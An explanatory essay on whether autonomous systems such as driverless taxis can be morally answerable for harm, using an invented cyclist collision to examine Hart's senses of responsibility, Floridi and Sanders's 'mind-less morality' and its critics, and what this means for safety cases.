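# Can autonomous systems be answerable for harm, and what would that add to a safety case?

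## What it means to answer for a harm, and how driverless cars raise the question

Philosophers, lawyers and safety engineers study responsibility for the harm that autonomous machines do, but they often mean different things by "responsibility". Driverless cars have made the subject practical. Some philosophers hold that an autonomous machine can itself be an agent, since it responds to its surroundings, acts unprompted and changes its own rules of behaviour. Others say that only people and companies can answer for what it does, or that sometimes nobody can. Engineers and regulators mostly work without settling this question.

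In an invented case, a driverless taxi is carrying a passenger home through a city on a dry evening. A week earlier, the company that develops its software updated the whole fleet after one of its safety engineers approved the release. A cyclist ahead pulls out to pass a parked van. The taxi's software has predicted that she will stay near the kerb, so the car starts to overtake, hits her and breaks her arm. The passenger is looking at a phone. A separate firm runs the taxi service and learns of the collision from an automatic alert.

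### The car and its software

An automated driving system (ADS) drives the taxi. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The order defines an ADS as hardware and software that together can perform the whole task of driving on a sustained basis, even if only under limited conditions. It takes its scale of levels from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard for these terms. At Level 2, a car can steer and brake at the same time, but a human driver must stay fully engaged. At Level 3, the lowest level that counts as an ADS, the human may stop driving but must be ready to take over on request. The taxi is at Level 4, so within its limits it needs no human ready to take over, and anyone inside is just a passenger. The "operator"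 in the order is therefore the entity that runs the vehicle on the road, here the taxi firm.

Those limits are the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the developer designed the system to work. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. It treats a developer's statement of level and domain as a promise to the public about what the feature can do. The collision with the cyclist happened inside the taxi's domain, so the system failed at something its developer had said it could do. If the car had been driving in snow it wasn't designed for, people would want to know who let it drive there.

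Developers train much of this software on driving data instead of writing every rule by hand. They generally train it before release and then send the result to the fleet as a new version, so the car does not keep learning on its own from each trip. NHTSA's crash reports are consistent with this, since they include the version of the system on board, but they don't establish how any one developer works. Some of the philosophical writing is about machines that keep changing their own behaviour after they leave the factory, and its conclusions may not apply to these cars. In the cyclist's case, the software has not changed since the update, and every taxi in the fleet runs the same copy.

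### Four ways of being responsible

In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of the word "responsible": role, causal, capacity and liability. Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* repeats his story of a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost the ship. The captain's post made him responsible for his passengers' safety (role). He was responsible for the loss of the ship, although he always said that the winter storms were (causal). The doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the mental powers a person needs before anyone can hold them responsible at all (capacity). The courts found him legally responsible (liability).

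Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt the list by keeping the first three senses, adding moral responsibility and leaving out capacity, which they assume human beings have. Nobody can assume a machine has it, and much of the dispute over machine agency is about capacity, even when it is described in other terms.

Causal responsibility is the loosest of the four and does not imply fault. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the injury but would not have been enough without it. By this test, the taxi's wrong prediction caused the broken arm. If the older version would have given the cyclist more room, the update and the engineer's approval of it were also causes. So were the parked van and the passenger's booking,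 without which the car would have been in another street.

Role responsibility means the tasks and duties that come with a position. The safety engineer had to judge whether the update was fit for release, and the taxi firm had to maintain its cars and keep them inside their domain. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can have tasks, because engineers give it some, but not duties. They also say that a fair role should be clear, suited to the context and achievable, and should not conflict with the holder's other tasks. An engineer whose job is both to ship on Friday and to stop anything unsafe has a badly designed role, however he carries it out. Organisations also make simpler mistakes. *What's my role?* (2024) mentions responsibilities that they never assigned, assigned to two people at once, or never communicated.

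Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation, and it does not always require fault. Negligence, the main basis for liability in common-law countries, requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the duty's scope. Under strict liability, a company may owe compensation for a defect even if, as in Johnson's example, it did everything possible to make the product safe. The cyclist might therefore receive money from a company although nobody had behaved badly towards her. An employer may also have to pay for an employee's wrong. That rule is hard to reconcile with the claim by Porter and colleagues that causing the harm is a necessary condition of liability, and *What's my role?* treats vicarious responsibility as needing no causal contribution.

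A person is morally responsible for what they did if they stand in the right relation to it for praise or blame to be appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may not be to blame for it.

### Giving an answer and taking the blame

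In a 1996 paper, Gary Watson distinguished two forms of moral responsibility, attributability and accountability. An action is attributable to a person when it comes from their values and so reveals something about them. Accountability involves other people, who make demands on the person and blame them for failing to meet those demands. Blame can be unfair in a way that a description of someone's character cannot, so accountability may need further conditions. Watson's example of someone it may be unfair to blame is a person whose squalid circumstances made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for the relevant standards.

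Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, added answerability to the other two terms in his title. A person is answerable for something when others can properly ask them to justify it. Suppose the safety engineer had noticed that the tests hardly covered cyclists who swing out round obstacles, and approved the update anyway to get home early. The approval reflects on him. The cyclist can ask why he thought the tests were enough, and since he has no decent reply, she can resent what he did. Now suppose the tests were thorough and no reasonable test would have caught the fault. She can still ask him why he approved the update, but this time he has an answer that clears him of blame.

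Answering for a harm takes what Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, calls basic responsibility, the ability to explain oneself as a rational being by offering a justification or an excuse. The explanation can be a poor one, but it has to be of that kind. If somebody shoves a man into a bystander, the shove explains the collision, but it isn't the man's reason for colliding. Gardner remarks that he might as well have been a fridge. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, makes a similar point about height, since "Why are you so short?" can at most be a request for an explanation, never for a justification. An engineer with the taxi's logs might be able to explain why the car pulled out when it did, but whether anything in the taxi could amount to its own justification for pulling out is disputed.

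Smith rejects the division into three. She thinks answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, and that accountability is just answerability where someone has broken an obligation to others. Shoemaker's counterexample is a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. He says her love reflects on her, but it would be pointless to ask her to justify it. Smith replies that such love does rest on reasons, which come from a shared history, and admits that she sees no way to settle their disagreement over such cases rationally. The disagreement bears on machines because Shoemaker thinks an agent can be responsible in one sense and not in another, while Smith thinks that if it makes no sense to demand reasons from something, it is not morally responsible at all. Shoemaker develops his view in a later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*,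 according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Porter and colleagues use only two kinds of responsibility and put the request for reasons under attributability, so the same label means different things to different authors.

"Accountable" needs the most care because it has two incompatible definitions. In the usage above, it means open to blame or some other moral sanction. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, who with J. W. Sanders argued that machines can be moral agents, uses a much weaker definition, under which an agent is accountable if it is the source of a morally good or bad action, whether or not blaming it makes sense. A follower of Floridi could call the taxi accountable for the broken arm and also say that blaming a taxi makes no sense, which would be a contradiction under the first definition. It is safest to write "accountable in Floridi's sense" for his meaning and to keep "accountable"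 alone for openness to blame.

### Control and knowledge

A tradition that goes back to Aristotle sets two conditions for moral responsibility. The person must have had enough control over what they did, and must have known what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, causing Mary to fall off and break an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse, unless his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he threw away the instruction booklet without reading it. Most writers require only that the harm was reasonably foreseeable, not that the person foresaw it.

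What counts as control is also disputed. Porter and colleagues require that the person could in practice have chosen not to cause the event. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza do not require this. In their theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its general entry, it is enough that the action comes from the person's own mechanism for responding to reasons.

In the cyclist's case, both conditions are doubtful for everyone. The passenger had no way to steer and had never heard of the update. The taxi firm could have kept the car in the depot, so it had real control over the trip, but it had hardly any over the manoeuvre, and its staff do not know how the software predicts where a cyclist will go. The developers know more than anyone, but they trained the software to make that prediction rather than writing the rules for it. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in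 *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, distinguish control over what a system can do from control over how it does it. In their example, engineers exercise the first kind when they build a car's ability to overtake, and the second requires understanding how the car will use that ability. They argue that engineers lose some of both. Part of their argument is about systems that learn in use, so that two cars of the same design come to drive differently, and this does not apply to a fleet running identical software. They also worry that people find it very hard to follow how a trained system gets from input to output, which does apply here.

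The safety engineer's responsibility is the hardest to judge. He could have kept the update off the road by withholding his approval. He knew that driving software can hit people, but not that this version would misjudge a cyclist beside a parked van. To hold him responsible, some philosophers would require him to have believed that exactly this kind of event might follow, while for others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, believing that someone might get hurt is enough. Nearly every engineer would have an excuse for nearly every surprise under the stricter view, while hardly anyone who releases a driving system could plead ignorance under the looser one.

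Responsibility is also hard to assign when many people contribute to a harm. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it predates cars that learn from data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the analysts Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner found it hard to blame any single person.

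The ADS controlled the car more directly than any of these people did, but this may not be the kind of control needed to answer for a harm. Computer scientists call a system autonomous when it can do complex tasks for long periods without human help, whereas in moral philosophy the word can mean acting on one's own authentic thoughts and motives. In their 2023 framework, Porter and colleagues assume that AI systems cannot be morally responsible because they cannot choose to act otherwise.

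A responsibility gap exists when nobody meets the conditions but it still seems that someone should answer for the harm. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines it as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much robust intuitions call for. A storm that destroys a house leaves no gap, because nobody can reasonably expect a culprit. Doubts about each person in the cyclist's case do not yet establish a gap either, because somebody may have been careless, and carelessness can be blameworthy.

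### Before the collision and after it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lets people outside the design team check the developer's reasons for accepting the remaining risk before driverless taxis carry passengers. An incident investigation reconstructs how a harm happened. It should identify changes that would make the same harm less likely to happen again, whether or not it finds anyone at fault.

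Regulators are involved in both. New UN rules, reported by UN News (2026) in June, require manufacturers to have audited safety management systems for the full life cycle of an ADS. These systems are the standing procedures an organisation uses to find and reduce risk. The January draft required an ADS to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). If the taxi were in the United States, NHTSA would have to receive a report within five calendar days of a company learning of the crash, because the ADS was driving and the car struck a cyclist. The agency uses such reports to look for defects that warrant a recall.

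Porter and colleagues cite an NHS England document that advises people who investigate patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because of its association with blame and liability. They think this worry is overstated, since a cause is only one of the things anyone would have to establish before blaming somebody.

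## A machine can be a moral agent without a mind

The taxi's software and the parked van both helped to cause the cyclist's broken arm, but hardly anyone would call the van an agent. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argued that some machines, unlike vans, are moral agents because they can be the source of good or evil actions. On their account, this is true even if the machines have no mental states or free will and nobody could sensibly blame them. Floridi and Sanders called this "mind-less morality".

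Floridi and Sanders came to the subject through the study of evil. Philosophers traditionally separate moral evil, such as war and torture, from natural evil, such as earthquakes and famine. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Evil*, they pointed out that autonomous software was producing cases that mixed the two. They also thought ethics had become lopsided, because environmental ethics had greatly enlarged the class of moral patients, the things that someone can treat well or badly, while the class of moral agents had hardly grown. It had come to include companies, but only because people can trace a company's actions back to human beings.

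Computer scientists call many programs agents. Facal (2026), in the conference report *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, notes that AI researchers often use the word without presupposing subjective experience or robust moral responsibility, and that this is in tension with philosophical usage. The 2004 argument is an attempt to find out how much of morality this kind of thin concept of agency can support.

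### Choosing what to observe

Floridi and Sanders argue that people disagree about what an agent is partly because they rarely say which features of a thing they are looking at. Their remedy, borrowed from computer science, is to state a level of abstraction, which is a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a declared kind of value and a statement of which feature of the thing it stands for, such as "speed in miles per hour". A description at a given level of abstraction is a model.

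They give the example of an overheard conversation. Anne, who may buy the object being discussed, says it has an anti-theft device and has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers with machines, says the engine is not the original and the leather is worn. Carole, an economist, says it holds its value but the spare parts are expensive. The object is probably a car, and all three can be right about it. If Delia joins them and considers everything Anne and Ben consider, her level of abstraction is lower, or more concrete, than theirs.

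At any given level, a thing that changes is a transition system. It has a non-empty set of states S and a family of transitions, which are relations on S that specify which states can follow which. A transition is external if it takes input or gives output, and internal otherwise. The same transition can be internal at one level and external at another. For example, someone who can observe a car's speed but not its accelerator pedal will see it reach 60 miles per hour with no apparent prompting, so the transition is internal. The transition becomes external when the pedal is also observable.

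In the loosest sense, an agent is anything that starts a change in its surroundings. A person does this, but so does an earthquake. To keep earthquakes out, Floridi and Sanders add three criteria:

- Interactivity: the thing and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without this being a direct response to something outside it.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the transition rules by which it changes state, so that it seems to learn from experience.

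This autonomy is much weaker than acting on one's own authentic motives. All three criteria apply only to what the observer can see, so a rock filmed for thirty seconds is not interactive, but it would be if the film were long enough to show it eroding.

### The matchbox machine

In 1961 Donald Michie described MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which he had built out of matchboxes and beads. It plays O and moves first. It has a matchbox for each of the about 300 positions it can face, counting symmetrical ones as the same. The beads in a box stand for the legal moves from that position, with a colour for each square. For each of MENACE's moves, of which there are at most five in a game, somebody finds the right box, draws a bead at random and puts an O on the matching square.

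If MENACE loses a game, the operator removes the bead it picked from each box. After a draw, he returns each of those beads with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more. Suppose a box holds two beads for each of three squares, and MENACE picks a red one. The chance of picking red from that box next time falls from 1/3 to 1/5 after a loss, but rises to 3/7 after a draw and 5/9 after a win. Over many games the losing moves disappear, until MENACE cannot lose.

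Floridi and Sanders look at the machine MENACE at three levels. At one level, an observer watches a single game. MENACE is interactive because it responds to its opponent's crosses, and autonomous because it picks one play over another when nothing the observer can see determines the choice. But the observer can't tell from one game whether MENACE's way of choosing ever changes, so at this level MENACE is not adaptable and therefore not an agent.

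Someone who watches a whole tournament sees MENACE lose less and less often. Ordinary statistics would show that its rule for choosing plays is changing with experience, so it meets all three criteria and is an agent.

A third observer opens the boxes, reads the operating instructions, and sees that the apparent new rule is only a different number of beads, added or removed by following one fixed instruction. To this observer, MENACE is still interactive and autonomous but no longer adaptable, so it is no longer an agent, even though only the observer's view of it has changed.

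That last verdict is hard to reconcile with a remark Floridi and Sanders make when defining adaptability. They say that adaptability may follow from the other two criteria if a thing stores its transition rules in its internal state, where the observer can see them. MENACE seems to do this, with its rule stored as beads in open boxes. They could reply that the beads are only data and the rule is the written instruction. Whether a machine adapts would then depend on where someone draws the line between rule and data. There is no obvious place to draw it in a trained neural network, whose learned behaviour lies in a huge collection of numbers.

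Floridi and Sanders take the tournament level seriously because most people who use software cannot read its code. *The Philosophy of Information as a Conceptual Framework* (Floridi, 2010) draws the same contrast with a vending machine, whose makers know everything that goes on inside it while its customers have only a simple interface. Floridi and Sanders think a level that hides the mechanism is the appropriate one for customers. Some odd things count as agents at such a level. One of their examples is a paint that changes its electrical properties when vibrations threaten to crack the structure under it. The paint is an agent if the observer can see the vibrations and the electrical changes but not how the paint works.

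### From agent to moral agent

Floridi and Sanders move from agents to moral agents by imagining two entities, H and W, watched through a security camera in a hospital. Both record information about a patient, use old and new information to change the temperature of her room, and revise their procedures based on which treatments have worked. These abilities make both of them agents. H then kills the patient, while W cures her.

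Floridi and Sanders call an action "morally qualifiable" if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and they count an agent as a moral agent if and only if it is capable of such an action. This principle leaves open whether results or intentions make an action good. By this standard H and W are both moral agents. One is a human being and the other is an artificial agent, and they challenge the reader to tell which is which.

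The film cannot show differences in motive, so the example persuades only people who already think the film shows enough. Floridi and Sanders therefore answer four objections, each about something the film leaves out.

They reply that an observer could add goal-directed behaviour to the list of observables, and that both H and W would show it. They prefer to leave it out because a level without goals also works for groups and institutions.

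Intention is a harder problem for this view, because W does not mean to cure the patient and is not aware of doing so. Floridi and Sanders reply that nobody has guaranteed access to another agent's mental states, so a judgement about agency should rest on what is observable. They think intent matters only later, when somebody asks whether the agent was responsible. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, object that people never feel each other's pain directly either, yet pain is central to moral judgement. They are right that something can matter even when it is hard to detect. Courts, for example, regularly infer what a defendant intended from what he did.

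The third objection is that machines are not free. Floridi and Sanders reply that artificial agents are already free in the sense of being non-deterministic, and that they pass the usual practical test: they could have acted differently if they had chosen differently, and they could have chosen differently. This test assumes that machines choose, which the objector denies. The appeal to non-determinism is also weak, because Floridi and Sanders themselves say that a transition typically looks undetermined because the level leaves out whatever would determine it, so a machine could gain freedom just because someone hid its internal workings.

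Floridi and Sanders accept most of the objection from responsibility, agreeing that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame an artificial agent. People can re-engineer one that does harm, but this is no more a punishment than raising a river's banks after a flood. They deny, however, that something must be open to blame to be a moral agent, because identifying the source of an evil action is separate from judging whether that source deserves blame. Parents correct children who are too young to be responsible. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a buried hiker is the source of something good, even though the dog is playing a game. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother despite doing his best to avoid both, and Floridi and Sanders call him a moral agent without responsibility.

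The examples show that moral talk covers more than blame. But parents correct a child partly so that she can one day answer for herself, and Oedipus could have explained what he was trying to do. The dog is the closest parallel to a machine, and nobody can ask a dog to justify anything. So a taxi could be accountable in Floridi's sense, as the source of the broken arm, without being answerable for it.

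### Thresholds and censure

Floridi and Sanders judge a machine good or evil by a threshold function rather than by its intentions. For a given level, the function f takes the values o(t) of all the observables at time t and returns another value. People agree in advance on a limit for that value, called the tolerance τ. The agent is morally good at that level if f(o(t)) ≤ τ at every time t, and evil if one of its actions breaks the limit.

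For a thermostat in a hospital ward, f could be the distance between the patients' actual well-being and what it ought to be. For an email filter, it could be the percentage of messages sorted wrongly. Even MENACE can be good or evil in a slightly contrived example. If a company sells it as the opponent in a computer game, f could be the number of games it needs before it never loses, since customers won't pay for an opponent they can always beat.

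Whether a machine counts as good or evil depends heavily on the function chosen. In the cyclist's case, f could measure how far the taxi's passing gap falls short of 1.5 metres, with a tolerance of zero. The taxi is then evil as soon as it passes her any closer than that. If f is instead the number of injuries per million miles, and the tolerance is the rate for careful human drivers, the same taxi may count as good even if it breaks her arm. Floridi and Sanders say that people set the tolerance by ethical judgement, and people also have to choose the function. The method therefore makes an existing moral standard precise, much as an acceptance criterion does in a safety case, but it does not help people find one.

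An agent that breaks its threshold is open to censure. Human censure ranges from mild disapproval through isolation to execution, and Floridi and Sanders propose three matching grades for artificial agents: monitoring and modification, or maintenance; removal to a disconnected part of the network; and deletion without a backup. They point out that anti-virus programs already offer similar choices for infected files, and they suggest that agencies for policing artificial agents might one day make sense. They also think that fifteen of the sixteen guidelines for ethical behaviour in the 1992 code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, could apply to artificial agents, and doubt only the duty to improve public understanding.

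For driverless taxis, the three grades of censure would mean patching the software, keeping cars in the depot, and permanently withdrawing a version. Companies can do all of these to a faulty product without judging it evil. It is also unclear what the censure would apply to. Deleting the copy in the car that hit the cyclist would leave hundreds of identical copies on the road, so the censure would have to apply to the whole version, which is better described as a recall.

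### The taxi at three levels

The taxi isn't one of Floridi and Sanders's own examples, so applying their three views of MENACE to it extends their argument. A witness who sees only the trip with the collision is like someone who watches MENACE play one game. The taxi brakes for a pedestrian, so it is interactive. It also changes speed when nothing the witness can see has prompted it, so it is autonomous. But one trip can't show whether its rules for passing cyclists ever change, so in this view the taxi isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent.

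Suppose a resident has filmed the taxis on that street for a year, through several software releases. Her films show that the taxis used to give cyclists plenty of room but have given them less since last week. If she has never heard of software updates, she will conclude that the taxis adapt, and at her level they look like agents.

She would be wrong to conclude this, because adaptability requires that a thing's own interactions change its rules. MENACE's beads change because of the games it has played. Somebody has to move them, but he follows a fixed instruction and a motor could replace him. The taxis drive differently because a company trained a new version and an engineer judged it fit for release. The training may have used recordings from the taxis' own trips, but then their interactions contributed only through the people who selected the recordings and decided when the result was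 good enough.

In that case the thing that adapts is the company together with its fleet. Floridi and Sanders count organisations as agents. Replying to critics in *Information Ethics*, Floridi (2008) complains that readers think only of robots and software and overlook hybrids, such as a driver with her car and its GPS, or a tank with its crew. So under their method there is an agent behind the cyclist's injury, made up largely of people.

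The developer has the third view, with access to the code, the trained numbers and the training records. Its engineers can see that the rules never change within a release, so the taxi is not adaptable and fails the test for agency. An engineer could inspect every number in the network and still not know why it predicted that the cyclist would stay near the kerb. The taxi would still fail, because the test depends on whether the observer can see the mechanism, not on whether anyone can understand it. Yet the difficulty of understanding the mechanism is one of the main reasons to doubt that any person can answer for the injury.

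### The designer's view

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, base their criticism on this difference between users and designers. They describe artificial agents as controlled by tables, which can be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. From the designer's view, an unmodifiable table makes an artificial agent different from a human one. They conclude that an agent with such a table is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

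Between releases the taxi is this kind of machine, so on their view its designer would be fully responsible. That is clear for a program with one author, but the taxi's designer is an organisation, and even if the whole group is fully responsible, the cyclist still doesn't know which of its members should explain the release to her.

Grodzinsky and colleagues also consider a machine that can modify its whole table and has technical counterparts of learning and intentionality. They argue that even if it met all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency, its designer would keep a strong moral responsibility. On this view, designers can't escape responsibility by building a machine that rewrites itself, because building it was also a choice.

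Floridi replied that he agreed with them entirely. He wrote that he had never attributed moral responsibility to artificial agents, and that the more powerful such agents become, the more care their designers must take. Perhaps people should never build some of them. He compared engineers to the parents of an adult serial killer. Others may blame the parents bitterly for how he turned out, but they will not go to prison for his crimes. The parents are responsible without being accountable, and engineers may be too.

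This conflicts with the original argument, in which accountability, in Floridi's sense, is necessary for responsibility. If engineers are not accountable for what a machine does, they cannot be responsible for it either. We can resolve this by specifying what each party is the source of. The engineers are the source of the design and the decision to release it, so they can be responsible for those, while the machine is the source of the particular manoeuvre. In the cyclist's case, the safety engineer could then answer for approving a version whose tests hardly covered cyclists, even though he was not the source of the manoeuvre.

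Floridi's reservation about the designer's view is that if a machine stops being a moral agent once someone can trace its behaviour to its design, neuroscience might one day show that human beings aren't moral agents either. The concern is fair, but it applies equally to his own example, in which MENACE loses its agency when someone looks inside. To protect human agency from neuroscience, he would have to say that people remain agents even when fully inspected, and then explain why MENACE does not.

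As evidence that artificial agents can do evil, Floridi describes an incident from September 2008. Google News picked up a reprint of a 2002 article about United Airlines' risk of bankruptcy. The reprint had no date, so the service ran it as current news. Other aggregators spread it, it became a headline on Bloomberg, and automated trading followed. The airline's shares fell from $12 to $3 and closed that day at $9.62. Nobody intended this, so the case supports Floridi's claim that software can cause serious harm without a malicious person behind it. But at the designer's level the harm has an ordinary explanation, which is that the software treated an undated article as new.

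### Who chooses the level

In *Un-making artificial moral agents*, Johnson and Miller (2008) object to the method's starting point. As Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri report the objection, morality already has its own level, with its own concepts and criteria, so it is illegitimate to move to a level without intentions and conclude that machines are moral agents there. That move assumes that morality does not require intentions, which is the question at issue.

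According to Floridi's reply, Johnson and Miller also accuse him of confusing autonomy within a level of abstraction with autonomy in general. They hold that there is no fact to discover about whether computers are moral agents, because human convention determines what counts as moral action. Floridi calls their article a caricature. He had claimed only that artificial agents are autonomous at a stated level, and he thinks critics should propose a better level instead of relying on more obscure ideas such as freedom and intentionality. He rejects the appeal to convention as relativism, because people can't decide by agreement whether raping a child counts as a moral action.

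His reply to the charge of confusion succeeds, since a claim about one level isn't a claim about all of them. But it also makes the conclusion much weaker. The claim that machines can be moral agents now means only that they meet three criteria when we ignore their internal workings, and Johnson and Miller could accept that.

Floridi has a better answer to the charge of begging the question, which he gives to another critic, Bernd Carsten Stahl. Levels of abstraction serve purposes, and some suit a given purpose better than others. A father's shoes are perfectly good ships for a child at play, but they would have been no use to Columbus. Levels can also be compared by how informative and coherent they are and how well they agree with the data. This also answers critics who deny that any level is natural and who find the one with the three criteria too artificial and simple to capture morality,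 because Floridi needs only a useful level, not a natural one.

But if we choose a level by its usefulness, we first have to say what we want it for, and people in the cyclist's case want different things. A resident who wants to know whether the street is safe to cycle on can treat the taxis as unpredictable objects whose behaviour changes, so a level that hides the mechanism suits her. Someone who wants to prevent the same collision from happening again needs the code, the training data and the release history, and at that level the taxi is not an agent. The cyclist wants to know who should justify the release to her, so she needs a level that includes what people knew and what their jobs required of them, and the camera in the hospital shows neither. Floridi's own rule for choosing levels therefore counts against calling the taxi an agent when someone is trying to find out what went wrong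 or who should answer for it.

One of Floridi's own examples supports this. In October 2007 a computerised anti-aircraft gun went out of control at a South African army training centre, killing nine soldiers and injuring eleven. The military first suspected a software fault, but the verdict in January 2008 was a mechanical problem combined with human negligence. Floridi uses the case to argue against the idea that such matters are open to interpretation, and it supports that point well, because the investigators found out something true. They did so by opening up the machine and looking at how people had behaved, and they did not need to decide whether the gun was an agent.

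Floridi and Sanders think that the search for a responsible individual often goes on too long. Many people contribute to a piece of software, and bought-in components and later maintenance add more. If people accepted that the source of an evil can be something other than a person, they could stop searching and deal with the source directly. The difficulty of finding a responsible individual is real, but it supports holding organisations accountable, which Floridi and Sanders also allow, more than it supports holding software accountable.

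In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) treat agency as something that emerges from social interaction and can vary with the observer and the setting, which is close to what happens to MENACE. They also see a danger in calling AI models agents. Companies may have an incentive to convince the public that their models are "agentic", because this can shift blame from the company to an opaque network. Floridi insists that designers stay responsible, which should prevent this shift as long as people distinguish "accountable" from "responsible". If a press release said the taxi was "accountable" for the collision, that would be true in his sense, but most readers would take it to mean that the company was not.

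### Whether behaviour is enough

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri think the method wrongly moves from "this is a moral agent at a certain level" to "this is a moral agent". They argue that describing a self-driving car as a decision-maker does not turn its computation into a conscious being with a mind. Floridi answers a similar worry about information by arguing that a level can reveal what is really there. Studying water at the level of chemistry, for example, does not make it merely a matter of opinion that water is H₂O. The comparison helps him less than it seems to, because MENACE no longer counts as an agent when examined more closely, whereas closer study of water confirms that it is H₂O.

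Their objection rests on a distinction between behaviour and action. On what they call the standard account, an action comes from an agent's mental states and can be explained by what the agent believed and wanted, whereas a machine only behaves. Floridi would call that account human-centred, and he has moved further from it since 2004. He titled a 2023 article *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*. Moritz College of Law's announcement of a lecture by him, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes AI as a radically new kind of agency, in which systems solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding or intention. In 2010 he dismissed speculation about whether future machines will be morally responsible as idle and a dangerous distraction.

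Other critics think the three criteria are too easy to meet, whether or not agency requires a mind. *From AI to Octopi and Back* gives the example of an octopus's tentacles, which meet all three but aren't agents. The example fits a driverless fleet, in which each car moves by itself but belongs to a larger organisation that decides where it may go and how it will drive in future.

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replaces the yes-or-no test with a profile. It covers how goal-directed and autonomous a system is, and how able it is to affect the world directly, plan far ahead and act for reasons. The taxi would presumably score high on direct effects, since it can break an arm, and low on long-term planning. Such a profile would not change from "agent" to "not an agent" when someone looked inside the system, and an engineer would learn more from it than from either label.

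Brey (2014) avoids calling artefacts moral agents. He uses "moral factor" for anything in a network of people and things that has moral implications, and a technology can be an important moral factor without being a moral agent. In the cyclist's case, this keeps most of what Floridi and Sanders wanted, because people can examine, judge and change the taxi's part in the harm without blaming the taxi. But the parked van is also a moral factor, so the term does not distinguish it from the taxi, as Floridi and Sanders's three criteria were meant to do.

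## What more a machine would need in order to be answerable

Floridi and Sanders separated moral agency from responsibility so that machines could count as moral agents. Most of their critics think the two belong together. On the standard account, a moral agent can reason about right and wrong and act on that reasoning, is expected by others to behave morally, and is responsible for what they do. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, lists these three features and gives the example of a man who finds a wallet, judges that he ought to hand it in, and takes it to the police. A robot that took every lost wallet to the police might do more good than he does, but on this account it would not be a moral agent unless it could also reason about why it should.

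Brey thinks the second feature is easy to meet because people already expect machines not to do wrong. The dispute is over the other two. Philosophers have proposed that a machine would need consciousness, the ability to act for reasons, free choice or intentions of its own, and some require several of these.

### Consciousness

Moral agency takes two capacities, according to Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*. One is the capacity to choose freely. If somebody injects a man with a drug that makes him helplessly angry, he has not chosen what he does next. The other is knowledge of right and wrong. For Himma this means being able to form concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", to grasp basic principles such as the one against intentionally harming people, to notice which facts bring a principle into play, and to apply it correctly in plain cases.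 Nothing here mentions consciousness, but Himma thinks both capacities presuppose it. His main argument goes through blame:

1. A moral agent is accountable, so it makes sense to praise or censure it.
2. It makes sense to praise or censure something only if it can feel states such as pride and shame.
3. Only a conscious being can feel pride or shame.
4. Therefore only a conscious being can be a moral agent.

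Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, summarises a longer version of the argument, in which free choice also requires conscious deliberation.

The second premise is the doubtful one. People also censure wrongdoers to uphold a standard, warn others or take the victim's side, and they can do all of this whether or not the wrongdoer feels ashamed. The premise also covers only blame. When the cyclist asks for a justification, she wants to know whether anyone had a good reason for releasing that version, and a reply given without shame might still tell her. So Himma could be right that an unconscious machine is never accountable, but showing that it is never answerable would take a further argument. Smith would need less persuading, because she treats accountability as one kind of answerability. On her view, a machine that could answer for breaking an obligation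 would also be accountable, so Himma's argument counts against its being either.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, gives two replies to arguments of this type. The first is that children and people with dementia are conscious, but others often don't hold them responsible. This shows that consciousness is not enough for responsibility, but Himma claims only that it is necessary. The second is that people blame companies, and boycott those that dump sewage in rivers, while knowing that a company feels nothing. This reply is much better, and it leads to the comparison with companies below.

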